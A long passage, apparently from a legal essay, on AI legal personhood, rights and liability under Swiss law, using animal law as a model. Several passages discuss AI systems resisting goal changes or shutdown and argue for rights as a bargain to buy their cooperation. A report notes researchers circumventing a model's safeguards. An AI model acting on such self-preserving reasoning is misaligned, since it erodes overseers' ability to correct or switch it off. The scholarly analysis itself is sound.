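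Whether a transfer works depends heavily on the numbers. It must exceed 1,000, or the AI will fight, and it must leave humans more than 3,000, or they gain nothing by exploiting the AI. Exploiting a peaceful AI must therefore be worth more than 4,000 to humans. Salib and Goldstein show that no transfer works if it is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000.

The promise is also hard to believe. Humans lose whatever the AI gains from its rights, so a capable system would expect people to withdraw the rights one day. Animal protection does not have this problem, because animals do not plan around the risk that parliament will repeal the Animal Welfare Act.

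Salib and Goldstein would give AI systems the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue over wrongs done to them, as companies can, because contracts benefit both sides. For example, people might offer computing power in return for a cure for a disease. Over many years, the gains from trade could outweigh what either side would win by attacking the other.

With the payoffs in the table, peace is better for each side than a surprise attack once future trade is worth more than 2,000 to each. But mutual attack would remain a stable outcome, because a side that does not attack an attacker still gets nothing. Trade makes peace worth choosing for a side that trusts the other to choose it too. Salib and Goldstein say that these rights are not a panacea.

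Humans also need something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that people may have something to sell for longer than many expect, even if AI systems become better at every task. A system's time could be so valuable that it would pay people to do the work where its advantage is smallest.

### Persons the law creates and persons it recognises

Alexander and colleagues argue that discussions of AI personhood often confuse legal identity with fictional personhood. They use "legal identity" for the law's recognition of a person who exists independently of it, as a human being does. They call companies fictional persons because a company exists only through the law, which can also dissolve it. In their analysis, even a river with personhood is an organisation of people with rights and duties concerning the river.

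They worry that treating every future AI system as an object would make the law incoherent. Somebody may want to marry a companion robot, leave it money or set it free, and none of this is possible with an object. They think object status may suit some future systems, but sufficiently advanced and distinct ones might have to count as persons.

Swiss law provides for bequests to animals without making them legal persons. If somebody leaves money to a dog, the heirs must look after the dog. A similar rule could deal with a gift to a robot, but the law on pets has no equivalent for marriage or emancipation.

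Legal identity would be hard to apply to software. The United Nations defines it by characteristics such as name, sex, and place and date of birth, and it ends with a death certificate. A model running in thousands of copies has no obvious date of birth, and it is unclear whether it would count as one person or thousands.

| Proposal | Rights for the AI system | Duties of the AI system | How the authors use animals |
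|---|---|---|---|
| Schirmer and Teubner: partial capacity | Powers needed to act for its user | Those that fit its role | Schirmer reverses the German animal rule; Teubner contrasts animals with electronic agents |
| Kurki: separable incidents | Whichever lawmakers choose | Whichever lawmakers choose | As a parallel case |
| O'Keefe and colleagues: legal actors | None required | About as broad as a human's | As beings that cannot break the law |
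| Salib and Goldstein: private law rights | Contract, property, lawsuits | Its contracts, perhaps more later | As the model for rights they find insufficient |
| Alexander and colleagues: legal identity | A natural person's basic rights, for some future systems | Those of a subject of the law | As objects whose harm the law traces to an owner |

### Whether a new class would hide the people responsible

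Simon Chesterman, a law professor at the National University of Singapore, accepts that lawmakers could create almost any kind of legal person. In *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), he concludes that most legal systems could give AI systems legal personality, but that none has to and none should for now.

He mainly objects to the comparison with companies. A company is a group of people, and its decisions can ultimately be traced to some of them, whereas an AI system is something people made. If it became the responsible person, its makers could blame it and deny that they controlled it.

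In *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Legal Personality*, Chesterman (2020) also examined what such a status might contain. A status with rights alone, like those some countries give to nature, would not help anyone harmed by an AI system. With duties alone, the system would own nothing to pay with, as the EU's expert group had also pointed out, and if a fund paid instead, personality would be "a mere formality". Commerce does not require a new legal person, since trading algorithms have long concluded binding deals on behalf of firms. Punishment does not require one either, since the authorities can put down a vicious dog or recall a faulty product without finding it guilty.

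Chesterman would rather have lawmakers require traceable code, strict duties of oversight and financial security for possible harm. Among future options, he lists an agency status that lets an AI system act for people but never in its own name. This status is close to Schirmer's partial capacity, so part of their disagreement may be about whether to call the result a legal subject.

O'Keefe and colleagues reply that giving an AI agent duties does not excuse its developers and users, who would have their own duty to ensure that the agent follows the law. If the agent had no duties, people could hand work to a machine that owes nobody the care a human worker would owe. The reply is convincing as long as both sets of duties exist and the developer or user has to pay. It would fail if a statute let a system's duties replace those of the company behind it.

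Companies already try to avoid liability without a new legal class for AI. *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not* (Schneier, 2026) describes a wrongful death suit against Character.AI, a chatbot company. The company argued that its users had a constitutional right to receive the chatbot's words, and that product liability did not apply because it offered a service. A federal judge in Florida accepted neither argument in May 2025. *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally* (Pasquale, with Abeba Birhane and Jelle van Dijk, 2024) warns that robot rights would most resemble corporate rights and could give AI companies legal immunity. Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists on 30 October 2026 that rights or legal personhood for AI systems risk obscuring human responsibility, Catholic World News reported.

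### Thinly funded entities that fail together

Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank takes an economic approach to AI personhood. According to the abstract of his paper, posted on Legal Theory Blog as *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), he treats personhood as a grant of limited liability and examines when people would still have enough reason to be careful.

Suppose a firm runs 1,000 delivery robots and makes each one a legal person with 100,000 francs of capital. If three robots each cause an injury costing 300,000 francs, the victims are owed 900,000 but can collect only 300,000. A single firm holding the same 100 million francs could pay them in full. Splitting a business into many companies normally costs money, but creating AI entities costs almost nothing, so requiring a minimum capital for each one gives victims little protection.

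If a defect in the model made every robot cause such an injury on the same day, the victims would be owed 300 million francs, and even the single firm would be 200 million short. Firms can normally hold less capital than their worst possible losses because accidents rarely happen all at once, but Zucca argues that entities running on the same model can all fail together.

Only the developer can fix the model, but under current rules it bears a small fraction of the harm. Zucca calculates that it would have to bear nearly all of the loss that the model's users cannot pay, and the full harm if nobody can observe how much safety work it does. He compares this with securitisation, in which a lender that sells on its loans must keep at least 5% of the risk. In the example, that would be 10 million of the missing 200 million francs. Insurance regulation would not solve the problem either, because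 it requires enough capital to survive 99.5% of outcomes, which can leave a developer with almost no reward for preventing the rarest shared failures.

Zucca does not rule out limited liability for AI entities. He would count all entities under common control together, make developers liable for defects in their models, and require developers to hold capital to cover that liability. He would judge capital rules by whether they encourage care as well as by whether firms stay solvent. These conditions concern the people and companies behind the entities, and lawmakers could impose them without making any AI system a person.

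### Keeping control

In *The Rights Monster* (2026), the neuroscientist Erik Hoel and Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, object to every kind of AI personhood. Hoel's summary, *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”* (2026), argues that rights exist to free their holders from control, so giving them to AI systems means losing control of those systems. People can copy an AI system at will, so if it could vote, its copies would soon outnumber human voters.

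They expect even modest rights to grow, because AI systems can argue for themselves, which companies cannot do, and people readily see them as human. They are particularly concerned about companies run entirely by AI, an idea they say Delaware is exploring. An AI system in charge of a company would in effect gain the company's rights, including the right to spend money on elections. They recommend that natural persons keep control, that AI systems be registered, and that courts be able to read how a system reached its decisions.

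Alexander and Simon (2026), who contributed to the work on legal identity, answer part of this objection in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*. They argue that even an AI system with the rights of a natural person could be required to have an off switch, because courts regularly balance one person's rights against other people's safety, as when they detain a dangerous suspect. Permanently deleting the system might violate its right to exist. Suspending it while storing its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) and current state would be reversible, and in their view legally acceptable in almost every case that matters for safety. They add that a system with rights may be more willing to cooperate with being switched off.

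This reply covers suspension but not copied voters or companies run by AI, which would require rules on who may vote or run a company. A legal right to suspend a system also cannot help if the system has escaped everyone's control.

Salib and Goldstein would answer that refusing rights is also risky, because a system that expects to be destroyed has little reason to cooperate. Their model and Hoel's argument lead to opposite predictions about what capable AI systems would do if given rights, and nobody has yet been able to test either prediction on the kind of system they describe.

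### What is known about sentience

The case for protection depends on whether AI systems can feel anything. Nobody can observe an animal's pain directly, but several kinds of evidence support one another. A dog has pain-sensing nerves much like a human's. Without having learned about pain from text, an injured dog guards the wound, avoids what hurt it, and behaves more normally after painkillers. The Federal Supreme Court reasoned similarly in 2009 when it gave weight to how closely monkeys resemble humans in their genes and perception.

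The inference is weaker for animals less like humans. The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness, issued by scientists and philosophers in April 2024, reports strong scientific support for consciousness in mammals and birds, and a realistic possibility of it in all other vertebrates and many invertebrates, including insects. In *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong warn that researchers still do not know which entities are conscious or how to test for consciousness.

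The evidence of feeling is much thinner for AI systems. A language model learns from text in which people describe their feelings, so it could produce a convincing account of pain without having any. Chesterman compares trusting such an account to giving a parrot legal standing for its eloquence. Having goals does not settle whether a system feels anything either. Salib and Goldstein cite experiments in which AI systems resisted attempts to change their goals, but they base their theory on behaviour so that it does not depend on feeling.

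Patrick Butlin and colleagues, in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), examined the internal workings of AI systems for features that scientific theories associate with consciousness. They found no strong candidate for consciousness among the systems of the time but no obvious barrier to building one. This method depends on the theories being right. Naaman and Pasquale (2026), in *The Dangerous Politics of AI Consciousness*, argue that no test can settle whether an AI system is conscious without further interpretation, because people will always dispute what the result means. Strictly, this is also true of dogs, but there is far more evidence to interpret in their case.

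Taylor Belrose, a former AI interpretability researcher, says in *AIs are not people* (2026) that AI can never be conscious. People can copy, reset and replay software, whereas an organism lives once and cannot return to an earlier state. This difference is real, but it does not show that a system feels nothing while it is running.

Hoel and Aguirre leave open whether machines could be conscious, but think today's neural networks are unlikely to be. They argue that any consciousness these systems have would be the wrong kind for personhood, which in their view requires one lasting subject with strong good and bad experiences. That argument is weaker against a separate class like the one in Swiss law, where animals do not have to meet the standard for personhood to be protected.

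Supporters and opponents of AI rights largely agree about current systems. Alexander and Simon say that today's large language models do not meet the leading criteria for natural personhood, which include sentience, but they want the law to be ready for later systems that might. That possibility is a much weaker basis for a protective class than Swiss lawmakers had in 2002, when nobody seriously doubted that dogs can suffer.

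Waiting for certainty also has risks. Eric Schwitzgebel's *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood* (2023) describes a choice between treating possible persons as disposable property and giving full rights to machines that may feel nothing. Even testing a possible person for safety might violate its rights. Bradley and Saad's *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) likewise describes the dangers of creating AI systems that threaten humanity and of mistreating any that deserve moral consideration.

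Some protection is possible without resolving this. In a critical account, Naaman and Pasquale report that the AI company Anthropic has banned abusive behaviour towards its models. Chesterman thinks laws against the wanton destruction of social robots might be justified to protect human sensibilities, which is also how he views laws against cruelty to animals. Hoel and Aguirre propose that developers build "qualiaphobic" networks, designed to have as little capacity for consciousness as possible, although this requires knowing which features produce consciousness.

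Another compromise could follow Swiss law on animal experiments and let an authority permit a safety test if the expected knowledge outweighs the harm to the AI system. Swiss authorities can weigh the harm to a monkey because they can grade the strain on it, but nobody yet has a comparable basis for grading the strain on an AI system.

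## Liability if Swiss law said that AI systems are not things

In Swiss law, a thing must be a physical object. A delivery robot is therefore a thing, but the software that steers it and a model's weights probably are not. Animals were things until 2003, so declaring that they are not things at least appeared to change their legal class. A chatbot has probably never been a thing, so declaring that it is not one would change even less.

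The Civil Code does not define "thing". Judges and scholars added the requirement that a thing be a physical object. This requirement causes the most trouble in the Product Liability Act of 1993, which makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they were not careless. The Act defines a product as any movable thing and adds electricity separately. Since parliament thought it had to name electricity and did not name software, it is hard to extend the definition to software.

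Scholars have argued for years about whether the Act covers "pure" software, which comes without a physical product, according to the Federal Office of Justice's background study for the government's AI policy, *Rechtliche Basisanalyse im Rahmen der Auslegeordnung zu den Regulierungsansätzen* (2024). Many recent authors think the Act should cover it despite the wording, but would like parliament to make this clear. Ariane Morin, whom the study cites, holds that AI producers are liable under the present text. The Federal Supreme Court had not ruled on the question by August 2024.

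Weights are a kind of data, and Swiss lawyers have also disagreed about whether anyone can own data. *Wem gehören meine Daten* (Thouvenin, 2017) surveyed the debate when it had only just begun. One author wanted a new kind of property right modelled on intellectual property, while another tried to solve the problem by linking data to things. The first author would hardly have needed to propose a new right if ordinary ownership law already covered data.

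### What a customer can claim today

Suppose a company in Winterthur stores accounts and order data for small businesses. It uses an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, to clear out old files. The agent mistakes a wholesaler's current records for outdated copies and deletes them. The wholesaler spends 150,000 francs reconstructing them and loses 50,000 francs in profit on orders it can no longer trace. The company licenses the agent's model from a developer abroad.

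The wholesaler's best claim is for breach of its contract with the company. Under Article 97 of the Code of Obligations, the wholesaler must prove that the company breached the contract, that the wholesaler lost 200,000 francs, and that the breach caused the loss. The company then has to pay unless it proves that it was not at fault. If the company promised to keep the records safe, their disappearance is enough to prove the breach. If it promised only to provide its services carefully, the wholesaler has to show what the company did carelessly, which is much harder.

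The company will probably argue that it chose a reputable product and that nobody could have foreseen the deletion. The Bundesamt für Justiz reports that some scholars worry that companies could escape liability too easily this way. The office sees no gap at present, because a court can treat the use of an AI system as careless in itself. A judge could ask why the agent had permission to delete current records and why the company had no backup, and the company would find the second question difficult to answer.

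 The company would also have to produce its own evidence on both points, since it bears the burden of proof.

Under Article 101, companies are also liable for the people they use to perform a contract, even if they chose and supervised those people carefully. Some scholars have suggested treating AI systems the same way, so that a company would be liable for a system's mistake as if an employee had made it. The Bundesamt für Justiz rejects the comparison for now, because an AI system has no legal personality and the office sees it as a technical aid whose user bears the risks. The office also warns that a hasty analogy could create gaps in liability.

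Exclusion clauses could create one such gap. Under Article 100, a company cannot exclude liability in advance for its own gross negligence, but Article 101 lets it exclude all liability for its helpers. If the agent counted as a helper, a clause in the company's standard terms might defeat the wholesaler's claim however reckless the deletion was. If the agent is only a tool, grossly careless use of it remains the company's own fault, and the clause has no effect.

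If the terms validly cap liability for ordinary carelessness at a year's fees of 12,000 francs, the wholesaler has to bear the other 188,000 francs of its loss. A court can also reduce the damages because of the victim's own conduct, as the court in St Gallen did for the woman bitten by the innkeeper's dog. If no cap applied and the judge deducted a quarter because the wholesaler should have kept copies, the wholesaler would receive 150,000 francs.

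### Victims without a contract

If the deleted records had belonged to a firm that had no contract with the company, that firm's position would be much weaker. Article 41, the general rule on fault liability, requires the victim to prove damage, unlawfulness, a causal link and fault.

Unlawfulness is the hardest of these when an agent deletes data. Destroying somebody's thing is unlawful because it violates their ownership. Causing a purely financial loss is unlawful only if the person responsible broke a rule meant to prevent that kind of loss. Records are probably not things, so deleting them may well count as causing a purely financial loss. The Criminal Code prohibits deleting other people's data without permission, but only if the offender acts deliberately, which the company did not. The victim's claim may therefore depend on whether the records are a thing, but it does not depend on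 whether the agent is a thing.

Under Article 55, an employer is liable for harm that its staff cause at work, without proof of fault, unless it proves that it took all due care or that the harm would have happened anyway. The article covers only harm caused by people, so the victim would have to link the deletion to an employee, such as the technician who gave the agent its permissions. The Federal Supreme Court has interpreted the defence narrowly since a 1984 case about a defective concrete shaft frame. It expects employers to organise their work properly and, where necessary, to check the finished product. A company that let an agent delete files without a trial run would have trouble meeting that standard. But Article 55 also requires unlawfulness, so the victim would still have to show that deleting the data was unlawful.

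Neither victim could claim against the developer under the Product Liability Act, which may not apply to software and covers only injuries and damage to things. The new EU directive also covers data, but the wholesaler could not claim under it because only human beings can.

The victim also needs evidence, and most of it is on the company's servers. Swiss courts do not allow a party to search its opponent's files in the hope of finding something, so the wholesaler has to name the documents precisely, for example the agent's activity log for the night of the deletion. The company must then hand them over even if they show that it is liable. If it refuses, the judge takes this into account when weighing the evidence, but according to the Bundesamt für Justiz, the refusal does not automatically count as proof. Courts relax the standard of proof for causation where the nature of the case makes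 strict proof impossible. The victim then only has to show that no other explanation is seriously likely.

The same study argues that fault liability will rarely be needed for AI, because stricter rules already cover important uses. Keepers of motor vehicles and aircraft are liable without fault and must carry insurance, so a person injured by a self-driving car or a drone can usually expect compensation. This is a good argument about physical accidents, but it does not apply to an agent that only handles files or money.

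### The government's plans

The Federal Council does not plan to fill this gap soon. It has opposed changing private law for particular technologies, because technology-specific rules quickly become outdated and general clauses usually cover new cases. A recent judgment supports this view. A politician had used an AI-generated fake video of a rival in an election campaign, and a civil court in Basel found that the video violated the rival's personality rights under a provision that does not mention AI.

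The Federal Council announced in *AI regulation* (2025), a press release of 12 February 2025, that Switzerland would ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and would continue to regulate AI sector by sector. General rules are to cover only matters that affect fundamental rights, such as data protection. Switzerland signed the convention later that year (Lagger, Chammah and Schellhas 2026, *Product Liability and Safety 2026*).

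The Federal Chancellery's *Regulation of AI* gave the end of 2026 as the deadline for opening a consultation on the bill. By 28 October 2026 the date had moved to spring 2027, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a page by the Federal Office of Communications (OFCOM). The office lists transparency, data protection, non-discrimination, supervision and risk assessment as the bill's subjects, and does not mention liability. Transparency rules could still help the wholesaler indirectly if they require companies to keep better records of what their agents do.

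Product liability law is more likely to change. The Bundesamt für Justiz sees a general need to modernise the Product Liability Act, though neither the government nor parliament had taken a position on this by August 2024. A parliamentary initiative now seeks to change the Act's definition of a manufacturer so that online platforms are responsible for defective goods. HANDELSVERBAND.swiss (2026), the Swiss retail association, supports the initiative because it wants domestic shops and foreign platforms to compete on equal terms. Adding software to the Act's definition of a product, as the EU has done, would be a separate amendment of a few words.

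### A clause copied from animal law

Parliament could also copy Article 641a. An AI version might read, "AI systems are not things. Where no special rules exist for AI systems, the provisions on things apply to them." The table compares this version with present law and three other invented rules, leaving aside exclusion clauses and any deduction for the wholesaler's own carelessness.

| Rule | What the wholesaler must prove | Who pays the 200,000 francs |
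|---|---|---|
| Present law | Breach of contract, loss and causal link | The company, unless it proves that it was not at fault |
| Copy of Article 641a | The same | The same |
| Copy without the default clause | The same | The same |
| Keeper liability for operators | Loss, unlawfulness and a causal link to the agent | The company, unless it proves due care |
| AI legal person with 20,000 francs | Breach of contract, loss and causal link | The AI person pays 20,000, and the company pays the rest only if it is also liable |

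The full copy makes no difference to the wholesaler because liability under Article 97 depends on whether the company kept its promise, regardless of the agent's status. A delivery robot would also remain a product under the Product Liability Act, since the provisions on things would still apply to it under the default clause.

If Swiss law copied its provision on animals to say that AI systems are not things, it could bring pure software under the law of things. The German text in droit-bilingue.ch's *Swiss Civil Code of 10 December 1907* (1907) applies the provisions on things to animals without qualification. All animals were things before 2003, so this only preserved the rules that already covered them. But many AI systems have never been things. If the provisions on things applied to every AI system, a program without a physical form could for the first time count as a movable thing,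 and therefore as a product.

That would help some people. If a faulty program for calculating medicine doses injured a patient, the patient could claim from its developer without first having to establish that the Product Liability Act covers pure software. But a judge could also decide that parliament only wanted to preserve the existing law, as it did for animals, and treat software as before. Any change would come from the second sentence of the clause. Parliament could achieve the same thing more reliably by adding the word "software" to the Act.

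### Leaving out the default clause

Without the second sentence, the clause would say only that AI systems are not things. The wholesaler could still rely on its contract, but a pedestrian knocked down by a delivery robot might lose a claim that exists today.

At present the pedestrian can sue the robot's manufacturer under the Product Liability Act without proving carelessness. If the robot were no longer a thing, the manufacturer could argue that it was no longer a movable thing, and so not a product. If that argument succeeded, the pedestrian would have to rely on fault liability or employer's liability. In 1990, German lawmakers relied on their default clause to close a similar gap in the law of theft.

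A Swiss court would have ways of avoiding this result. It could treat the wheels, brakes and casing as ordinary things and only the control system as AI. The pedestrian would then still have a claim if the brakes had failed, but perhaps not if the software had failed to recognise a person on the pavement. The court could also rely on the purpose of the Act, which is to protect people from defective products. The manufacturer would still have a new argument, and the pedestrian would have to pay a lawyer to answer it.

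The owner of the robot would also be worse off. If a passer-by smashed it, the owner could no longer simply claim damage to their property, and would have to find another reason why the damage was unlawful.

Self-driving cars would cause fewer problems. The Road Traffic Act makes the keeper of a motor vehicle liable, and a car would remain a motor vehicle even if the law no longer classed it as a thing, so victims would still be protected. Keeper liability for animals likewise survived the 2003 reform unchanged because it applies to animals specifically, whether or not they are things.

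### Treating operators like animal keepers

A different reform would leave the legal classification of AI systems unchanged but make their operators liable in the way animal keepers are. An operator would pay for the harm its system does unless it proved that it took all due care in choosing, instructing and supervising the system, much as in the European Parliament's 2020 draft.

The idea appeals to lawyers because animals and AI systems both act in ways that the person in charge did not choose. Scherer suggests that courts could apply the common law rules for wild animals to especially risky systems, such as autonomous weapons, and the rules for domestic animals to systems that seem harmless or have a good safety record. Mayrhofer's Munich dissertation, *Außervertragliche Haftung für fremde Autonomie* (2023), compares liability for human, animal and technical agents, with particular attention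 to the risk that victims cannot enforce their claims.

Swiss law offers two models of liability, one for the keeper (*Halter*) of an animal and one for the keeper of a car. Only the keeper of an animal can escape liability by proving due care. Scherer's distinction would put dangerous AI systems under something like the rule for cars, and other systems under something like the rule for animals or a milder one.

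If parliament applied the rule for dogs to AI systems and the wholesaler's contract promised only careful service, the wholesaler would no longer have to find out what the company had done wrong. If the agent's log for the night of the deletion were incomplete, the doubt would count against the company, as it did against the brewery whose horse bolted.

A victim without a contract would gain even more, since they would otherwise have to prove fault. But keeper liability also requires unlawfulness. Unless parliament added that the loss of data counts as damage, the company could admit that it was the keeper and had been careless, and still argue that it had not unlawfully harmed anyone. This question rarely arises under Article 56, because dogs mostly injure people or damage things, but it would often arise with AI agents that work with files.

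### Updates from the developer

The most serious objection to the comparison is that an operator might not control the system as a keeper controls an animal. In 1978 the Federal Supreme Court held the rider of the hired horse liable because she controlled it. The Winterthur company decides which tasks the agent gets and which files it can reach, but the developer decides how the model behaves and can change that overnight.

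Suppose the agent had worked without a mistake for two years, until the developer replaced the model on the evening before the deletion. The company could neither refuse the update nor examine it. A stable owner does not face this risk, because nobody can retrain his horse overnight from another country. If the company had tested the agent thoroughly and supervised it as well as possible, it might be able to prove due care. The wholesaler would then have no claim under the new rule against the company, or against the developer, which would not be the keeper.

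But a company can take many precautions without understanding how the model works. A rider doesn't control a horse's thoughts either, and courts still expect a fence around the pasture. The company could have kept a backup, made the agent hold files for 30 days before deleting them, or required an employee to confirm large deletions. A court that applied the strict Swiss standard could easily find the company liable for lacking these safeguards. The objection is stronger where no such safeguard exists, for example if an agent gives harmful advice in a live conversation.

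Parliament could also treat the developer as a second keeper. The two would then be jointly liable, like a couple who keep a dog together. The wholesaler could claim all 200,000 francs from the company in Winterthur, which would have to recover a share from the developer abroad. Under the Code of Obligations, the loss should normally fall first on whoever caused it by their own fault and last on anyone who is liable without fault. But the company would have to prove the developer's fault, perhaps in a foreign court, and its licence may also exclude the developer's liability.

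### One defect in many places

Accidents involving animals are also distributed differently from those involving AI systems. Dog bites involve different dogs on different days, and one dog's bad temper does not make other dogs bite. Insurers can estimate such losses fairly well, which is one reason liability insurance for dogs is cheap.

If 500 companies used the same model and the same update made each agent delete one customer's records, the losses would total 100 million francs. An insurer covering 100 of those companies would owe 20 million at once, perhaps after years of paying nothing. It could buy reinsurance, charge much higher premiums or exclude shared failures from its policies. If it excluded them, compulsory insurance would be of little use in the event victims have most reason to fear.

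Keeper liability does have an advantage here, because each of the 500 customers could sue a different company for 200,000 francs. Many of those companies could pay, whereas a single developer might go bankrupt under claims of 100 million. However, each company would have a reason to prevent only its own loss. The developer could have prevented all 500 losses with one better test before releasing the update, but it would pay nothing unless the companies recovered their money from it. Zucca's argument that developers should bear nearly all of the loss that users cannot pay applies to this case too.

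Keeper liability therefore suits mistakes in using an AI system better than defects in the model. It gives the company a reason to keep backups and limit permissions. A rule that makes developers liable for their software, including for the loss of data, would suit defects in the model better, because the developer can repair them. A country could have both rules, just as the driver of a car and its manufacturer can both be liable for the same accident.

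### An AI legal person with 20,000 francs

Finally, suppose that parliament made the agent a legal person and the company gave it 20,000 francs. The wholesaler wins its case against the agent, collects 20,000 francs and is still owed 180,000. It will receive the rest only if somebody else is also liable.

If the company is still the wholesaler's contractual partner, it is probably liable for the agent. The Bundesamt für Justiz refuses to treat AI systems as helpers partly because they have no legal personality. If the agent had legal personality, that objection would no longer apply, and the company would be liable for it under Article 101 much as it is for a subcontractor. The company could not excuse itself by showing that it had selected the agent carefully. Giving the agent legal personality might therefore strengthen the wholesaler's claim against the company.

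The company could avoid this by excluding liability for helpers in its standard terms, which Article 101 allows, or by having the agent conclude the storage contract in its own name. In the second case the company would have promised the wholesaler nothing, and the wholesaler would have to argue that the company had abused the agent's separate personality by giving it so little money for such risky work. Scherer describes a similar exception for American companies, whose shareholders can become liable if they knowingly failed to invest enough to cover the company's debts. Swiss courts also ignore a company's separate personality in cases of abuse, but rarely, and the wholesaler would bear the cost of the lawsuit.

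A company could already do almost the same thing with a subsidiary, since the minimum capital of a Swiss limited liability company is 20,000 francs. If the subsidiary ran the agent, signed the contract with the wholesaler and had only that capital when the records disappeared, the wholesaler would again be about 180,000 francs short. A duty to insure the agent for at least the value of the records it can delete would protect the wholesaler in both cases, whether the agent was legally a person, a thing or neither.

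## Ownership, shutdown and representation under the same rule

The Winterthur company whose agent deleted the wholesaler's records only licensed the model behind it from a developer abroad, which kept the weights. Most businesses that use AI are in the same position, so a clause that takes AI systems out of the law of things would change little about who controls them.

### Who controls an AI system now

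A developer's control over an AI system has several sources. Copyright protects the program code, but its protection of the weights is doubtful because an automatic training process, not a human author, sets those numbers. Developers therefore keep the weights secret, on servers that they own or rent, and let customers send requests over the internet. Their contracts determine what customers may do and when the developer can end their access.

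An operator controls much less than the developer. The Winterthur company can stop using the agent, but it cannot copy or repair the model. The state can give orders to both the developer and the operator.

Developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Anyone with enough computing power can then run, copy and change it.

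The table lists six powers over an AI system. The third column assumes that parliament adopts only the sentence "AI systems are not things", without any special rules.

| Power | Who has it now | Effect of the sentence alone | Special rule that would change more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell | The developer, who mostly sells access | None for software; doubt about robots | A ban on sales, or a permit for buyers |
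| Copy | The developer, or anybody if the weights are public | None | A limit on copies, or a register of them |
| Alter | The developer, and operators if their contract allows it | None | A ban on harmful changes, with an exception for safety |
| Switch off | The developer, the operator, or the state by order | None | A duty to keep the system running |
| Delete | Whoever holds the weights | None | A duty to preserve the weights, or a ban on wanton deletion |
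| Seize | The state, also on behalf of creditors | None for software; doubt about robots | An exemption like the one for pets |

Robots are different because their owners rely on the law of things to sell them or recover them from a thief. A default clause would preserve those rules.

Some of the special rules could follow animal law. Switzerland banned the cropping of dogs' ears in 1978, when dogs were still legally things, and a ban on certain changes to AI systems could take the same form. But developers often change a model to make it safer, so exceptions to the ban would matter more than they do for dogs.

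Copying has no close parallel in animal law, and it complicates seizure. When the authorities took the horses from the farm in Hefenhofen, the farmer no longer had them. An official who takes a copy of a model's weights leaves the debtor with the original. To seize the model effectively, the official would have to find every other copy and have it locked or deleted.

### Two models withdrawn by letter

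On 9 June 2026 the AI company Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, was for a small group of partners working on cyber defence. Three days later the US Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence to export or transfer either model to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

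Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). The government had learned that Amazon researchers had got around Fable's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to produce code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same code, but it still trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The department lifted the controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 30 June, and access returned the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the outcome a fragile truce.

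The department never published its legal basis. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) thinks it most likely used export regulations that cover intangible "technology" as well as goods. Weights fit that definition best, but they never leave Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model. Whether remote use counts as an export is far from clear, and in January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog adds that the letter named the two models, not particular outputs, and that the department's own export bureau has said potential access is not a "release".

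The legal dispute is therefore about what "export", "release" and "technology" mean. A declaration that AI systems are not things would have helped neither side, since the regulations cover technology whether or not it is a thing. The order also left Anthropic with most of its powers, including keeping the weights and improving the safeguards, but the company could not offer the models to the public for almost three weeks.

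The Commerce Department has often sent letters of this kind to stop exports of chip-making equipment to China and does not publish them, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Anthropic complied with the directive but disagreed with it. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models under a statute that sets out a transparent and fair process.

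The administration has since drawn up a framework for the most advanced models. It calls the framework voluntary, but the Center for American Progress considers it voluntary in name only (*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*). The government had still not published the framework in mid-October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was unclear which models it covered.

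### Weights in a bankrupt company

Switzerland has also changed who controls digital assets without changing their legal class. If a company goes bankrupt while holding somebody else's property, the owner can ask the bankruptcy administration to hand it over, but until 2021 the statute gave this right only for things. The Federal Council described the effect in the official gazette, the Bundesblatt (2020). If a cloud provider went bankrupt, the administration might switch off its servers to save money, and a business that kept its accounts or customer list there had no statutory claim to get its data back.

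Parliament added two articles to the debt enforcement act rather than declaring that data are things. Chambers' *International Fraud and Asset Tracing 2026* (2026) dates the reform to 2021. Article 242a lets customers reclaim crypto-based assets such as bitcoin from a bankrupt company if the company had promised to keep them available at all times and it is clear which assets, or what share of a common pool, belong to whom.

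The assets are part of the bankrupt estate only if the company alone had actual power over them. If a transfer requires two keys and the customer holds one, the coins stay outside the estate. The Federal Council took this test from case law on ordinary things and noted that it works equally well for assets without a physical form.

Article 242b of the *Federal Act on Debt Enforcement and Bankruptcy* covers data and could apply to an AI model. Model weights are presumably data, since the Federal Council wanted the article to cover all data, even data without market value. If a hospital in Lausanne adapts a model to its own X-ray reports and stores the adapted weights with a cloud provider that goes bankrupt, the hospital could demand access to the weights or their release by proving a legal or contractual entitlement. If the bankruptcy administration rejects the claim, the hospital has 20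 days to sue, and nobody may destroy or use the data until the court's decision is final. The hospital pays the costs of the handover.

The ban on destruction limits the power to delete a model, whether or not the model is a thing. But it protects the hospital rather than the model, so if nobody with an entitlement comes forward, the administration can let the weights be lost along with the servers.

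### Keeping the weights of retired models

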